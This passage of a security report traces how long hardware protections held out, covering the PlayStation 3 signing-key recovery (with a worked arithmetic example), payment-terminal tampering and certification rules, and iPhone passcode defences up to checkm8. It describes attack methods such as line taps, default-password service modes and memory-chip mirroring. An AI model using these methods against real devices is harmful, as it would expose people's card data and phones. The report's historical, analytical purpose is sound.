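d = (82 × 23 − 10) / 45 = 1,876 / 45.

Here 1,876 leaves a remainder of 58, and the inverse of 45 is 9. Multiplying 58 × 9 gives 522, which leaves a remainder of 17, so d = 17.

An attacker who has the private key, 17 in this example, can sign any program. For a program with hash 50, reusing k = 23 gives s = (50 + 45 × 17) / 23 = 53 (mod 101). The pair (45, 53) is then a valid signature for that program, made without Sony's involvement.

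The hackers calculated the private signing key from signatures that Sony had sent to every customer. The key was never in the console, so no tamper resistance there could have protected it. The signatures were in encrypted files, so fail0verflow first needed the keys from the isolated core. A stronger core might have delayed the discovery, but the mistake was in software on Sony's premises.

### The key releases and the lawsuit

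The group published its method but no keys. Within days Hotz used a similar technique to obtain what the BBC called the master key, and by 3 January 2011 he had put it online (SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011)). Fail0verflow disagreed with his decision and said it would help pirates. The release was a class break, and Sony had sold more than 41 million consoles by then, according to Sony Computer Entertainment America's *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011). Prado notes that Sony could not easily revoke the key because the start-up sequence depended on it.

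Sony sued Hotz, two members of fail0verflow and others on 11 January, under US laws against computer fraud and circumventing copy protection. Hotz denied the allegations and disputed the California court's jurisdiction. He and Sony settled on 31 March, before the judge ruled on jurisdiction. *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, bars Hotz from breaking into any Sony product or distributing tools for doing so. Each violation costs $10,000, with a cap of $250,000 for distribution. The judgment could restrain Hotz, but by then the key had been public for more than three months.

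Sony regained some control through updates. New games required new system versions, so owners of modified consoles had to choose between their modifications and the latest games. In October 2012, almost six years after launch, another set of keys appeared online that decrypted the earliest start-up program Sony could still update. According to the security blog Good Enough Security, hackers could use these keys to decrypt and modify any future system version.

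*PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony* (2012) reports that people close to Sony doubted this break was more serious than earlier ones. A reader commenting on a blog post by Schneier (2012) called it the end of the road. The reader's view fits the design better, because the boot loader that unlocked this program was one of two parts that Sony could not update in consoles already sold.

### Whether Linux kept the hackers away

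In the December 2010 talk, Steil took his argument about Linux a step further. He proposed starting the count when Sony closed the system, which reduced four years to 12 months, about the same as for the Xbox 360. The choice of starting point makes a large difference (times are approximate):

| Break | From launch, November 2006 | From the Slim, September 2009 | From the removal on older models, April 2010 |
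|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's glitch, January 2010 | 3 years 2 months | 4 months | before the removal |
| USB dongle, August 2010 | 3 years 9 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| fail0verflow's talk, December 2010 | 4 years 1 month | 15 months | 9 months |

The best evidence for fail0verflow's claim that Linux support delayed attacks is the group's own conduct. A member told the BBC that the console "became a valid target" when Sony removed Linux, and that the break then took months. The claim also fits an earlier episode, when Linux was still available and hackers got around the block on 3D graphics. Sony closed that workaround, and no wider attack followed. But the group had a reason to present its work as a response to Sony's decision, and its members had spent much of the previous three years on the Wii, which may also explain why they came to the PlayStation 3 late.

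The other two breaks fit the claim less well. Hotz broke the hypervisor through Linux, which older consoles still had at the time. Steil says the Slim's lack of Linux prompted Hotz, but Hotz told The Register that the challenge mattered more to him than any practical use. The dongle's makers were selling a piracy tool, as Steil concedes in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, and some of his readers doubted that anyone could have developed the dongle in the few months after April 2010.

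Another explanation, which Hotz gave, is that the PS3 held out so long because its design was strong. "From day 1, the PS3 was secure," he said, because Sony had introduced all its protections at once, whereas Apple had added the iPhone's gradually, which let hackers study the early versions. This may explain why he needed hardware to get in, but it does not explain very well why the console held out for four years, because fail0verflow found elementary mistakes in several layers within months. Encryption had hidden many of these mistakes, so the console's security depended partly on nobody being able to read its code.

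The console may also have held out because few capable people were trying to break it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* calls the Linux argument over-simplified, since people had been trying to break the console for money long before Sony removed Linux. The article suggests that the most skilled hackers stayed away while Linux was available, and that those who wanted to sell piracy tools were not good enough to break the console alone. If so, both the design and the Linux option helped protect it. A former hacker quoted in TheSixthAxis' *PS3 OtherOS* had no doubt that others had already reverse-engineered the console and kept quiet, but the article offers no proof.

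The claim that attackers started only when Sony removed Linux is therefore too strong. Official Linux access probably delayed the deepest attacks, though one console isn't enough evidence to tell by how much. (Microsoft later gave Xbox One owners an official developer mode, which provides a second case.) Such access removes the motive only for people who want what the maker is willing to allow, and the dongle's makers wanted to sell a way to play pirated games.

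## Payment terminals against criminals and researchers, 2006 to 2026

Console hackers usually published what they found, because they wanted to run their own software or make a name for themselves. Thieves who break into payment terminals want card details and PINs, and they gain by keeping quiet, so the public record for terminals is much thinner. A break comes to light when the police catch somebody, or when researchers buy a model and take it apart. By 2008 manufacturers had offered more than 200 types of terminal in Europe, and according to Drimer and colleagues, three computer scientists at Cambridge, nobody before them had published an open evaluation of any. The record is too patchy to work out how long terminals held out, but it shows where attackers got in. The card industry's rules show how long the industry is willing to trust a design.

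### How a terminal protects its keys

A payment terminal protects its messages to the bank with secret keys. It keeps the keys in memory that loses its contents without power, and a small battery powers this memory and the tamper sensors while the terminal is off. Most of the sensors are simple circuits, and a controller erases the keys if somebody breaks or bridges one.

Ingenico, one of the two largest manufacturers, put about 20 million terminals of its Telium 2 series into use. Stennikov and Yunusov, in *POSWorld*, their paper for the Black Hat Europe conference of 2020, describe what they found inside one. Four pressure switches sit on the same surface as the keypad's contacts and open if somebody damages the case. A wire mesh covers the chip-card reader, so a drill that cuts a wire also cuts off the current through it. Other sensors react to abnormal voltage, which guards against glitching,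 to high temperature and to anyone who connects to the debug port. When a sensor trips, the processor wakes up if necessary, erases the keys and sets a permanent flag. After that the terminal displays a warning and refuses to run its payment program normally. (The software refers to two meshes, but the terminal on the researchers' bench had only one.)

In many terminals the hard compound around the main circuits, known as potting, has a mesh of its own inside it.

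Banks and shops can't check a terminal's security themselves, so they rely on certification. The manufacturer pays a laboratory to examine each terminal model, and a card organisation approves it based on the laboratory's report.

### A paperclip and a needle, 2008

The Cambridge researchers chose two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, a model that by then belonged to Verifone, Ingenico's main rival. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

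Both models had passed Visa's evaluation, which required that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a bug to steal PINs cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or set off the detection.

The Ingenico terminal was the better defended of the two. Opening the case released a switch, a mesh filled one layer of the circuit board, and four more contacts guarded the keypad. A ring connected to the battery surrounded those contacts, presumably to stop anyone from bridging them with an injected conductive liquid. The Dione had a single contact to detect opening and nothing to detect drilling from behind. But its processor and keypad shared one block of potting, which made key presses hard to intercept.

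None of this protected the line between the terminal and the customer's card. During a payment, the card sent its details to the terminal and the terminal sent the PIN to the card for checking, both unencrypted on British cards. On the Ingenico, a bent paperclip could reach the line through existing holes in the circuit board, from a rear compartment that users could open to add expansion cards. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a small hole in the back and pushed in a needle. With some practice, either tap took minutes, and no sensor reacted. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN during a purchase.

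A thief could use this data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card, because the chip also held the stripe's data. The copy would work in cash machines abroad and in some British ones. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the project page by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, puts the cost of the equipment for recording and analysing transactions at a couple of hundred pounds. Neither terminal met any of Visa's four conditions.

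The bank's keys, by contrast, seemed fairly well protected in both models. This judgement rests on inspecting the hardware, since the researchers report no attempt to extract the keys. It fits their main complaint that the designers had worked hard to protect the wrong things. The sensors protected secrets that mattered to the banks, while the customer's PIN travelled along an unprotected line a few centimetres away.

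A better terminal would have solved only part of the problem. The banks could have issued cards able to receive an encrypted PIN, but Drimer and colleagues estimate that these would have cost perhaps $1 more per card, over 70 million accounts. Even these cards could have been vulnerable. A card sends the terminal a list of the ways of checking a PIN that it supports, and in eight of the 15 cards they examined this list had no digital signature. An attacker between the card and the terminal could alter it so that the terminal sent the PIN unencrypted. Visa had also recommended in 2002 that the copy of the magnetic stripe data on the chip have a different security code, which would have made the stolen data much less useful, but British banks were still issuing cards with an exact copy in February 2008.

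The researchers also described an attack they had not yet built, in which a thief would slip a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot. The circuit would lie between the card's contacts and the reader and transmit everything that passed between them, without triggering any of the terminal's sensors. The researchers doubted that anyone could make a cheap, compact terminal that resisted this attack, and if they were right, the laboratories had been certifying models against a standard that none could meet.

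### How the banks and manufacturers replied

In November 2007, three months before the broadcast, the researchers sent their findings to Visa, both manufacturers and APACS, the British banks' trade association. Visa downloaded the report but never acknowledged it. Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions, and Verifone passed responsibility to the organisations that had approved its terminal.

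APACS disputed the risk, telling the researchers that tampering was harder than they described, that criminals had simpler methods and that very few British terminals had been tampered with. It kept both models in service. The point about simpler methods has some merit, since the researchers themselves mention petrol stations where staff took card data from the local network and watched customers type their PINs. However, the existence of easier frauds does not mean the terminals met their certification requirements.

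The banks described the Ingenico terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated", after an international scheme for testing secure products. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that also oversees security certification, answered that certified products must have a public report, and that this terminal had only been evaluated outside GCHQ's supervision. APACS had approved it using a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated", though few shopkeepers would have known how it differed from "certified".

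### What criminals did, and what is known about it

Criminals had been tampering with terminals before the Cambridge study. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), a shorter version of their report with newer cases, describes how Shell withdrew chip-and-PIN terminals from its British petrol stations in 2006 after a fraud that involved tampering. Shell went back to reading magnetic stripes for some months. The supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business to Verifone and left the market.

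In August 2008 police caught criminals in Ireland who had posed as service engineers and hidden Bluetooth transmitters inside supermarket terminals. The criminals could then collect card data by walking past the till. The Irish Times reported that 9,000 cards had been copied.

The sums involved are harder to establish. In 2008 the researchers knew of two cases in which prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure amounts. A year later they cited a conviction for £2 million of fraud through tampered terminals, with the potential for a further £16 million. British losses from counterfeit cards came to £169.8 million in 2008, but that figure does not separate out losses from tampered terminals.

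The most alarming case has the weakest public evidence. In October 2008 newspapers reported that criminals had fitted tiny mobile-phone modules into terminals during manufacture or soon afterwards, before they reached any shop. The modules periodically called Pakistan to deliver card details and PINs by text message, and they could also receive instructions. Drimer and colleagues treat this as an operation exposed by the police, citing a Telegraph article. Much of the detail in the press came from Joel Brenner, then the head of American counterintelligence, including the claim that the terminals were altered at a factory in China or shortly after they left it. The altered terminals looked untouched but weighed slightly more, so investigators reportedly went from shop to shop with scales. The existence of terminals with hidden modules seems well supported, but the claims about who fitted the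 modules, and at what point, rest on what officials told journalists.

An attack at the factory avoids tamper response almost completely. Before anyone loads the bank's keys, the terminal has none to erase, and a worker on the production line can fit a module before closing the case. The card industry's rules cover manufacturing and transport up to when the keys are loaded. Under the 2022 edition from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), manufacturers must fill in this part of the form, but the information is "not currently validated". The council's 2020 testing guide describes a check of documents and procedures, which would be unlikely to reveal a bribed worker.

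In the United States, thieves later found it simpler to replace the whole terminal. In 2011 the craft-shop chain Michaels found that thieves had replaced PIN pads with doctored ones in about 80 of its shops. The following year the bookseller Barnes & Noble found tampered PIN pads in 63 shops and stopped using PIN pads in all of them. Both companies disclosed the tampering themselves. A thief who brings a modified terminal can take as long as necessary to defeat its sensors at home. The thief then takes away the shop's own terminal with its sensors intact, and may have no use for its keys.

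### Getting in through the software

Later researchers mostly attacked the terminals' software. In 2018 and 2019 Stennikov and Yunusov found serious flaws in Ingenico's Telium 2 series and in Verifone's VX 520 and MX series. The terminals shipped with default passwords anyone could find with a web search, and owners of the Ingenico terminals could not change theirs. The passwords opened service modes with undocumented functions, some more than twenty years old. Errors in those functions let the researchers run their own code.

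The Verifone models had no separate chip for encryption, so the main program handled card data and PINs, and anyone who controlled it could read them. Ingenico included a separate chip, but it made little difference, which surprised the researchers, because PINs and stripe data still passed unencrypted through the main program. They attributed this partly to payment software companies that had not used the available security features. An attacker could also copy a terminal's configuration to an identical model and use the copy to send refunds to stolen cards, since banks tended to trust whatever an approved terminal sent.

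Newer terminals often run Android, the smartphone operating system. Lell and Shriwas's *Smarter is not always wiser* describes one such model as basically a phone. Seven people from the German company Security Research Labs spent a week on it. They pressed buttons during start-up to reach a maintenance mode of the boot ROM, which let them read and replace the terminal's software. Because the chain of trust was incomplete, the terminal started their altered version without checking a signature. A publicly known exploit from 2020 then gave them full control of the operating system, because the manufacturer had released the terminal with Android 7 and without the fix. They could intercept all the data the terminal processed, including card details. They estimated that an attacker in a shop would need the terminal for only a few minutes.

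The Worldline Yomani XR shows how a separate chip can limit the damage from a break-in. In 2025 an independent researcher, Stefan Gloor, obtained a root shell on this terminal, which means full administrator's control of its Linux operating system, through a service connection that accepted a login without a password. Linux ran the terminal's ordinary business functions, but a separate secure processor handled the card and the PIN, and the root shell did not reach it. No one has shown a similar flaw in the secure processor, though an attacker with the root shell might still interfere with updates or network traffic.

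These cases also show a limit of tamper response that a better mesh would not remove. The sensors erase a terminal's keys but leave its programs and circuit board in place. A researcher can therefore open one terminal to learn how the model works, then attack another without opening it. The terminal to be opened can be bought second-hand for only $20.

Where the method is public, the attackers hardly ever had to defeat the mesh. They tapped a line beside it, logged in through a service mode, or exploited old software. A mesh protects only what the designer puts behind it, and for years many designers left the customer's PIN outside. The Irish transmitters and the phone modules are less clear, because they went inside the case and the accounts leave out how the criminals avoided the sensors. The record does not show that the mesh is very hard to beat, because a thief who can get a PIN with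 a paperclip has no reason to attack the mesh, and the bank's keys are less useful to most thieves than a list of cards with their PINs.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

PCI SSC, which the card companies set up to run a common standard, replaced the old $25,000 and ten-hour conditions with points for effort, much as in the European method for smartcards. The minimums in the council's 2022 rules show which secrets it guards most closely:

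| What the attacker is after | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Keys that protect card data | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, by a bug in the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| PINs, from sound, radiation or power use | 26 | 13 |
| Data passing through the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Control of the screen, to request a PIN at the wrong moment | 18 | 9 |
| Magnetic-stripe or contactless card data | 16 | 8 |

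The points don't translate into dollars, but they show that the keys still get the strongest protection. The card reader, where the Cambridge researchers placed their taps, needs little more than half as many points. One reason for the gap is that a key can expose far more than a single reader. Another may be that a slot open to every customer's card is hard to defend at any price.

The rules nevertheless address much of the 2008 criticism. The card slot must not have room for a foreign object alongside a card, a requirement aimed at the thin circuit the researchers predicted. Customers must be able to see the slot's opening and any wires coming out of it. The terminal must encrypt the PIN between the keypad and the card reader unless the whole path lies in a protected area. The council concedes that "virtually any physical barrier" can be overcome with enough time and effort, and says it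 aims to make fraud less likely and limit its consequences.

The way laboratories are paid has changed less. The Cambridge researchers had warned that a manufacturer will choose the laboratory that tests least strictly. Under PCI SSC's *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020), the manufacturer still pays the laboratory directly. The council does review each report, and it keeps two samples of every newly approved model so that it can test them against attacks unknown at the time of approval.

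Version 7.0 of the rules, published in May 2025, made 59 changes. One of them, according to Malone, raised the minimum strength of a terminal's security keys from the 112 bits accepted in version 6 to 128. The new version also lets shops install outside applications, such as those for loyalty schemes. Ingenico's *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026) explains that these must run in an isolated environment without access to card data. Given the software breaks of the previous years, the terminals' security will depend a good deal on how well manufacturers build that isolation.

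### How long the industry trusts a design

Every approval expires, normally six years after the next version of the requirements takes effect, according to the 2020 guide. PCI SSC has repeatedly postponed the expiry dates. Version 3 approvals were due to expire in April 2020, but the council extended them by a year because of supply problems during the pandemic, according to VikingCloud's *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration*. The guide gives April 2023 for version 4, but Moneris' *e355* lists a Verifone terminal with a date one year later. PCI SSC's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) added a year for version 5.

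PCI SSC has extended version 6's expiry date twice, first in *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2024) and again in a June 2025 bulletin, which moved it to April 2032. The first model approved under version 7 was the A77, and PAX Technology's *PAX Leads Industry as First Payment Terminal Manufacturer to Achieve PCI PTS* (2025) gives its expiry as April 2035.

Counting from the publication of each version gives the longest time for which a design can stay approved:

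| Version | Published | Expiry before extensions | Latest expiry | Years from publication to latest expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2010 | April 2020 | April 2021 | 11.0 |
| 4 | June 2013 | April 2023 | April 2024 | 10.8 |
| 5 | September 2016 | April 2026 | April 2027 | 10.6 |
| 6 | June 2020 | April 2030 | April 2032 | 11.8 |
| 7 | May 2025 | April 2035 | April 2035 | 9.9 |

The industry plans to trust a design for about ten years but ends up trusting it for eleven or twelve. Ingenico gives a figure of 10 to 12 years. These are maximums, because a model approved late in a version's life gets less time. The council accepted new version 6 models until June 2026, and the last of them will have just under six years of approval.

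These figures come from a schedule and don't measure how long terminals resisted attack. For example, PCI SSC explained the version 5 extension by citing a shortage of technicians and hardware and the difficulty of replacing terminals built into other machines. It acknowledged that older models may resist some newer attacks less well, but did not expect one more year to increase risk materially. That may well be right, but the council published no test results with the decision.

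From version 6 onwards, approval of a terminal's built-in software expires every three years unless a laboratory re-examines it for certain weaknesses. The mesh and the chip have no equivalent scheduled re-test. Checking software more often makes sense because many of the known breaks came through it, although attacks on hardware also improve with time.

An expiry date fixed in advance lets the industry retire a design without waiting for somebody to break it in public. This might also be a model for AI chips, but it works only if people then remove the expired hardware. Terminals do not switch themselves off when their approval ends, and according to PCI SSC's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*, each card company decides whether shops may keep buying and using expired models. Under the council's programme for terminals that encrypt card data until it reaches the payment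 processor, expired models may stay in use for another five years, according to the payment company Bluefin. A terminal that met the rules of April 2010 could therefore still have been taking cards in April 2026.

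## iPhones until 2020: from a copied memory chip to the Secure Enclave

A payment terminal erases its keys when someone opens the case. An iPhone has to keep working after its screen is replaced, so Apple protects the owner's data with a passcode instead. Most passcodes have only four or six digits, and a computer can try a million combinations in moments. The protection therefore depends on where an attacker can try passcodes and how often.

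### Why an attacker has to guess on the phone itself

Every iPhone's main chip contains a 256-bit root key, the UID (unique ID), fused into the silicon at the factory. Software can pass data to an encryption circuit that uses the UID and get the result back, but it cannot read the UID itself. According to Apple's *Glossary*, the phone turns the passcode into an encryption key by running it through this circuit many times, which Apple calls tangling. That key unlocks other keys, which decrypt the files.

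An attacker who copies the phone's storage to a computer can't open it there, even with the right passcode, because the computer lacks the UID. The UID has too many possible values to guess (the number has 78 digits), so each guess at the passcode has to go through the phone's own chip.

Apple set the number of repetitions so that one guess takes about 80 milliseconds, as Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains. For four digits this gives

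10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Longer passcodes take much longer:

| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| Six lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |
| Ten digits | 10 billion | 25 years |

On average an attacker needs half that time, and less if the owner chose a common code. The 80-millisecond delay is enough to protect a long passcode, but the security of a four- or six-digit one depends on the limit on attempts. Current iPhones impose a one-minute wait after the fourth wrong attempt, rising to eight hours after the ninth, and the tenth disables the phone. Owners can also set the phone to erase its data after ten failures. Ten guesses give an attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code, so attackers look for ways around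 the limit.

### The FBI and the iPhone 5c, 2016

On 2 December 2015 an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the FBI seized the iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the suspected attackers, according to a Justice Department report quoted by The Black Vault. The phone, an iPhone 5c, was locked and had no Secure Enclave.

The FBI asked the National Security Agency for help, but the agency could not get in. The FBI then asked Apple for a version of the operating system without some of its security features (Skorobogatov, *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, 2016). It could not write one itself because the phone's chain of trust accepts only software that Apple has signed. Apple refused, saying it would never undermine the security of its products, and on 16 February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring it to help. Government lawyers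 asked for a delay less than 24 hours before a hearing on the order. On 28 March they dropped the case because the FBI had opened the phone without Apple. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

For five years most people credited an Israeli company, Cellebrite, with unlocking the San Bernardino iPhone. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that the tool had come from Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the Post's account. Mark Dowd of Azimuth had found a flaw in code that let accessories connect to the phone's charging port. His colleague David Wang used it to get initial access, then added two more exploits that gave him full control of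 the main processor. Wang then wrote software that tried every passcode without triggering the phone's automatic erasure. According to 9to5Mac, the FBI paid $900,000 for the tool, which Wang called Condor. A Vice source had separately given the same name.

The iPhone 5c used its main processor to check the passcode and enforce the limit on wrong guesses, so anyone who could rewrite the software on that processor could remove the limit.

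The case also shows that a way to break into a phone can be nearly ready before the public knows about it. FBI director James Comey told Congress on 9 February and 1 March that the bureau could not get into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that his testimony was accurate when he gave it. But Fortune (2018) reports that one FBI unit already knew of an outside vendor whose technique was 90 percent complete, and that the technique was ready by 16 March, after the unit asked the vendor to prioritize it.

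### Resetting the count with a copied memory chip

Several experts had suggested a cheaper method: copy the phone's memory chip, try some passcodes, then restore the copy. Comey dismissed the idea on 24 March 2016, saying "It doesn't work". Six months later Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, published a working demonstration.

The iPhone 5c recorded wrong passcode attempts in the same flash memory chip as its other data, and it could not detect when someone had restored an older version of the contents. Skorobogatov removed the chip from the circuit board, attached it to a connector and made a backup. He could then enter six wrong passcodes before the phone imposed a one-minute wait. At that point he switched the phone off and restored the chip from the backup, which returned the count to its earlier value and let him start again.

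Each round of six guesses took about 90 seconds. Trying every four-digit code would take

10,000 / 6 × 90 seconds = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours.

Skorobogatov later made complete clones of the chip, so one could be in the phone while equipment restored another. This halved the search time to about 20 hours. A six-digit passcode would take about three months. Using clones also avoided wearing out the original chip, since flash memory survives only a few thousand rewrites and a six-digit search would need more than 160,000.

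The parts cost less than $100, but the work took considerable skill. Strong glue held the chip to the board, and removing it could have destroyed both. Apple used an undocumented protocol to communicate with the chip, and a simple copy did not start the phone until Skorobogatov found hidden areas of the memory. He thought most of these obstacles relied more on obscurity than on sound design. The difficulty of the work helps explain the gap between his $100 and the FBI's $900,000, as does the risk. The FBI had only one phone with the evidence on it and could not risk ruining it, whereas Skorobogatov could practise on broken phones from eBay.

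The iPhone 5c went on sale in September 2013, so the FBI's purchase came two and a half years after launch and the public demonstration three years after. Earlier attackers had already got past an iPhone's attempt limit by cutting the power after a wrong passcode, before the phone could record it. Apple responded by recording each attempt before checking it, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), a study of how well phones protect their data. Skorobogatov got around that change by letting the phone record the attempts and then removing the record.

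### What the Secure Enclave took over

In the same month as the iPhone 5c, Apple released the more expensive iPhone 5s. Its A7 chip was the first with a Secure Enclave, which has its own boot ROM, operating system and protected area of memory. The Enclave also had its own UID, checked passcodes and enforced the limit.

When the owner types a passcode, the main processor passes it to the Enclave, which mixes it with the UID and tries to unlock the keys. If the passcode is wrong, the Enclave imposes the wait. An attacker who controls the main processor can submit guesses but cannot shorten the waits or obtain the UID to test guesses on other hardware. The passcode therefore stays secret unless the attacker also defeats the Enclave's protections.

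*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes how researchers extracted the UID from an iPhone 4, a 2010 model without an Enclave. They used a known flaw in the start-up code to send the encryption circuit as many requests as they liked, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. After 200 million recordings they could work out the key, which removes the need to guess the passcode on the phone itself. On a phone with an Enclave, control of the main processor's start-up code would not let them send those requests.

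Apple strengthened the Enclave with almost every new chip. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* lists the changes:

| Chip | First iPhone | What the chip added or already had |
|---|---|---|
| A8 | iPhone 6, 2014 | Encrypted memory, and a separate storage chip connected only to the Enclave |
| A9 | iPhone 6s, 2015 | Protection against leaks through power use |
| A10 | iPhone 7, 2016 | Keys that can depend on how the phone was started |
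| A11 | iPhone 8 and X, 2017 | Detection of old memory contents that someone has put back |
| A12 | iPhone XS, 2018 | A storage chip with its own key and tamper detection |

Skorobogatov suggested testing his method on the iPhone 5s and 6, which use the same type of flash memory. The separate storage should defeat it on the iPhone 6, at least, because restoring the flash memory does not change the Enclave's own records. The Enclave also defends against glitching with circuits that stop its clock if the voltage or frequency leaves the normal range.

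The Enclave does not protect everything on a locked phone, however. Apple sorts files into classes. For the strictest class, the phone removes the keys from memory about ten seconds after it locks. For the default class, which most apps use, the keys stay in memory from the first time the owner enters the passcode until the phone restarts. This allows a locked phone to fetch email and show who is calling, but an attacker who breaks the operating system of a phone in this state can read much of its data without knowing the passcode. Police forces keep seized phones charged for this reason. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* recommends that Apple move more data into the strictest class.

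### The firmware key, 2017

Apple encrypted the Enclave's operating system, so for years outsiders knew little about it. The slides for *Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor* (Mandt, 2016) still listed basic open questions, including which services the Enclave offered and how well it resisted attack. In August 2017 a hacker called xerub published a key that decrypted this software for the iPhone 5s, whose A7 chip was almost four years old.

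The released key decrypted only Apple's program, which is the same on every phone of the model. Access to the owner's data depends on the passcode and on the UID, which differs from phone to phone. Some news reports nonetheless treated the release as the end of iPhone security. David Schuetz noted at the time, in a post quoted in *iPhone Secure Enclave Firmware Key Found* (Tsai, 2017), that the release did not include a key to the area where the Enclave stores its data. Apple told Threatpost (2017) that user data would not be at risk even if the key was genuine. Unlike the PlayStation 3's private key, the released key also did not allow anyone to sign a modified program.

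The release ended the secrecy of the code. Researchers could now look for mistakes in it, which MacRumors (2017) pointed out could eventually lead to weaknesses. A design that depended on secrecy would have been in trouble, but no public attack on user data followed directly from the release.

### GrayKey, from 2018

The first strong evidence that someone had beaten the Enclave's attempt limit came from the GrayKey, a small grey box with two charging cables. Grayshift, an Atlanta company founded in 2016, sold it to police forces and did not want the public to see it. Malwarebytes' *GrayKey iPhone unlocker poses serious security concerns* (2018) described it from an anonymous source's account. An investigator connected a phone for about two minutes and then unplugged it. The phone kept trying passcodes by itself and displayed the correct one on its screen, after about two hours in the cases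 the source had seen. According to Grayshift's documents, a six-digit passcode could take three days or longer.

One version cost $15,000 and worked only on the network where the police had set it up. A $30,000 version worked offline and had no limit on the number of phones, so a laboratory that opened 100 phones would pay $300 for each.

A leaked screenshot showed an iPhone X with an estimate of two days and four hours to find a six-digit passcode. If that covered all million codes, each guess took about a fifth of a second. The Enclave should have disabled the phone after ten wrong guesses. The iPhone X, with its A11 chip, was Apple's newest model and had been on sale for only about four months when Malwarebytes published its article in March 2018.

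Grayshift never explained its method, so the evidence that it broke the Enclave is indirect. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* infers that the box probably contained exploits for both the Enclave and the operating system, because control of the operating system alone should not allow unlimited passcode guesses. Police records from Arizona support this, listing a completed passcode recovery on an iPhone X that had a six-digit code and that nobody had unlocked since it was switched on.

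GrayKey's speed is less certain. The forensic software company Elcomsoft reported that GrayKey could guess quickly only if the owner had unlocked the phone since the last restart. Otherwise it made one guess every ten minutes, so trying every code would take about 70 days for four digits and 19 years for six. Yet in August 2018 Grayshift recovered a six-digit passcode from an iPhone X for the Seattle police in just over two weeks. At ten minutes per guess, that is only enough time for about 2,000 guesses, or 0.2 percent of the possible codes. Either the phone had been unlocked since its last restart, or the owner had chosen a code that Grayshift tried early, or the ten-minute figure did not always apply.

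Apple responded in 2018 by making iPhones stop exchanging data with unfamiliar USB devices after an hour without use. GrayKey could reportedly get around this by 2019. In January 2020 an FBI warrant application indicated that the bureau had used GrayKey on a locked iPhone 11 Pro Max, a model that had been on sale for about four months. It is unclear from the document whether the FBI recovered the passcode or only read data whose keys were still in memory.

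### checkm8, September 2019

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the iPhone's boot ROM. The previous public one came from George Hotz in 2010 and affected the iPhone 3GS and 4, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019).

An iPhone has a repair mode in which the boot ROM waits for a computer to send it software over USB, so the boot ROM handles outside data before any other program runs. The boot ROM had a use-after-free error, meaning that its code freed a block of memory but later used it as if the contents were unchanged. An attacker who filled the block in between could make the boot ROM run unsigned code.

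The flaw affected every chip from the A5 to the A11, and therefore every iPhone from the 4S to the X. The oldest of these had been on the market for almost eight years and the newest for just under two. Apple could not correct any of them. It had already removed the flaw from the A12, released a year earlier, but was still selling the iPhone 8 with the vulnerable A11. (The next public boot ROM flaw, for the A12 and A13, appeared in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).)

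checkm8 was a class break that gave boot-level control of the main processor. But the attacker had to have the phone in hand, connect it to a computer and repeat the attack after every restart. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, in an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks security flaws, wrote that it did not open data protected by the Enclave without the owner's passcode or fingerprint.

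The attack was much less useful against a locked phone because it required a restart, which wipes the file keys from memory. Only the Enclave can restore them, and it needs the passcode to do so. An attacker using checkm8 therefore controlled the phone, but most of the owner's data stayed encrypted. Turning on the main processor's debugging features did not help either. According to a 2016 Apple presentation, this makes the Enclave switch to a different key, after which the existing data can never be decrypted.

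In 2013, Trail of Bits had used Hotz's boot ROM flaw to guess passcodes and read the owner's data, which was possible because the affected phones had no Enclave. The iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c also lack one, so checkm8 should allow the same attack on them. The iPhone 5s and later models have an Enclave, so an attacker needed a further exploit. Checkm8 was still valuable to forensic companies, and *Data Security on Mobile Devices* considers it almost certain that Cellebrite used it to extract what it could from phones up to the iPhone X.

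### The Enclave's own boot ROM, 2020

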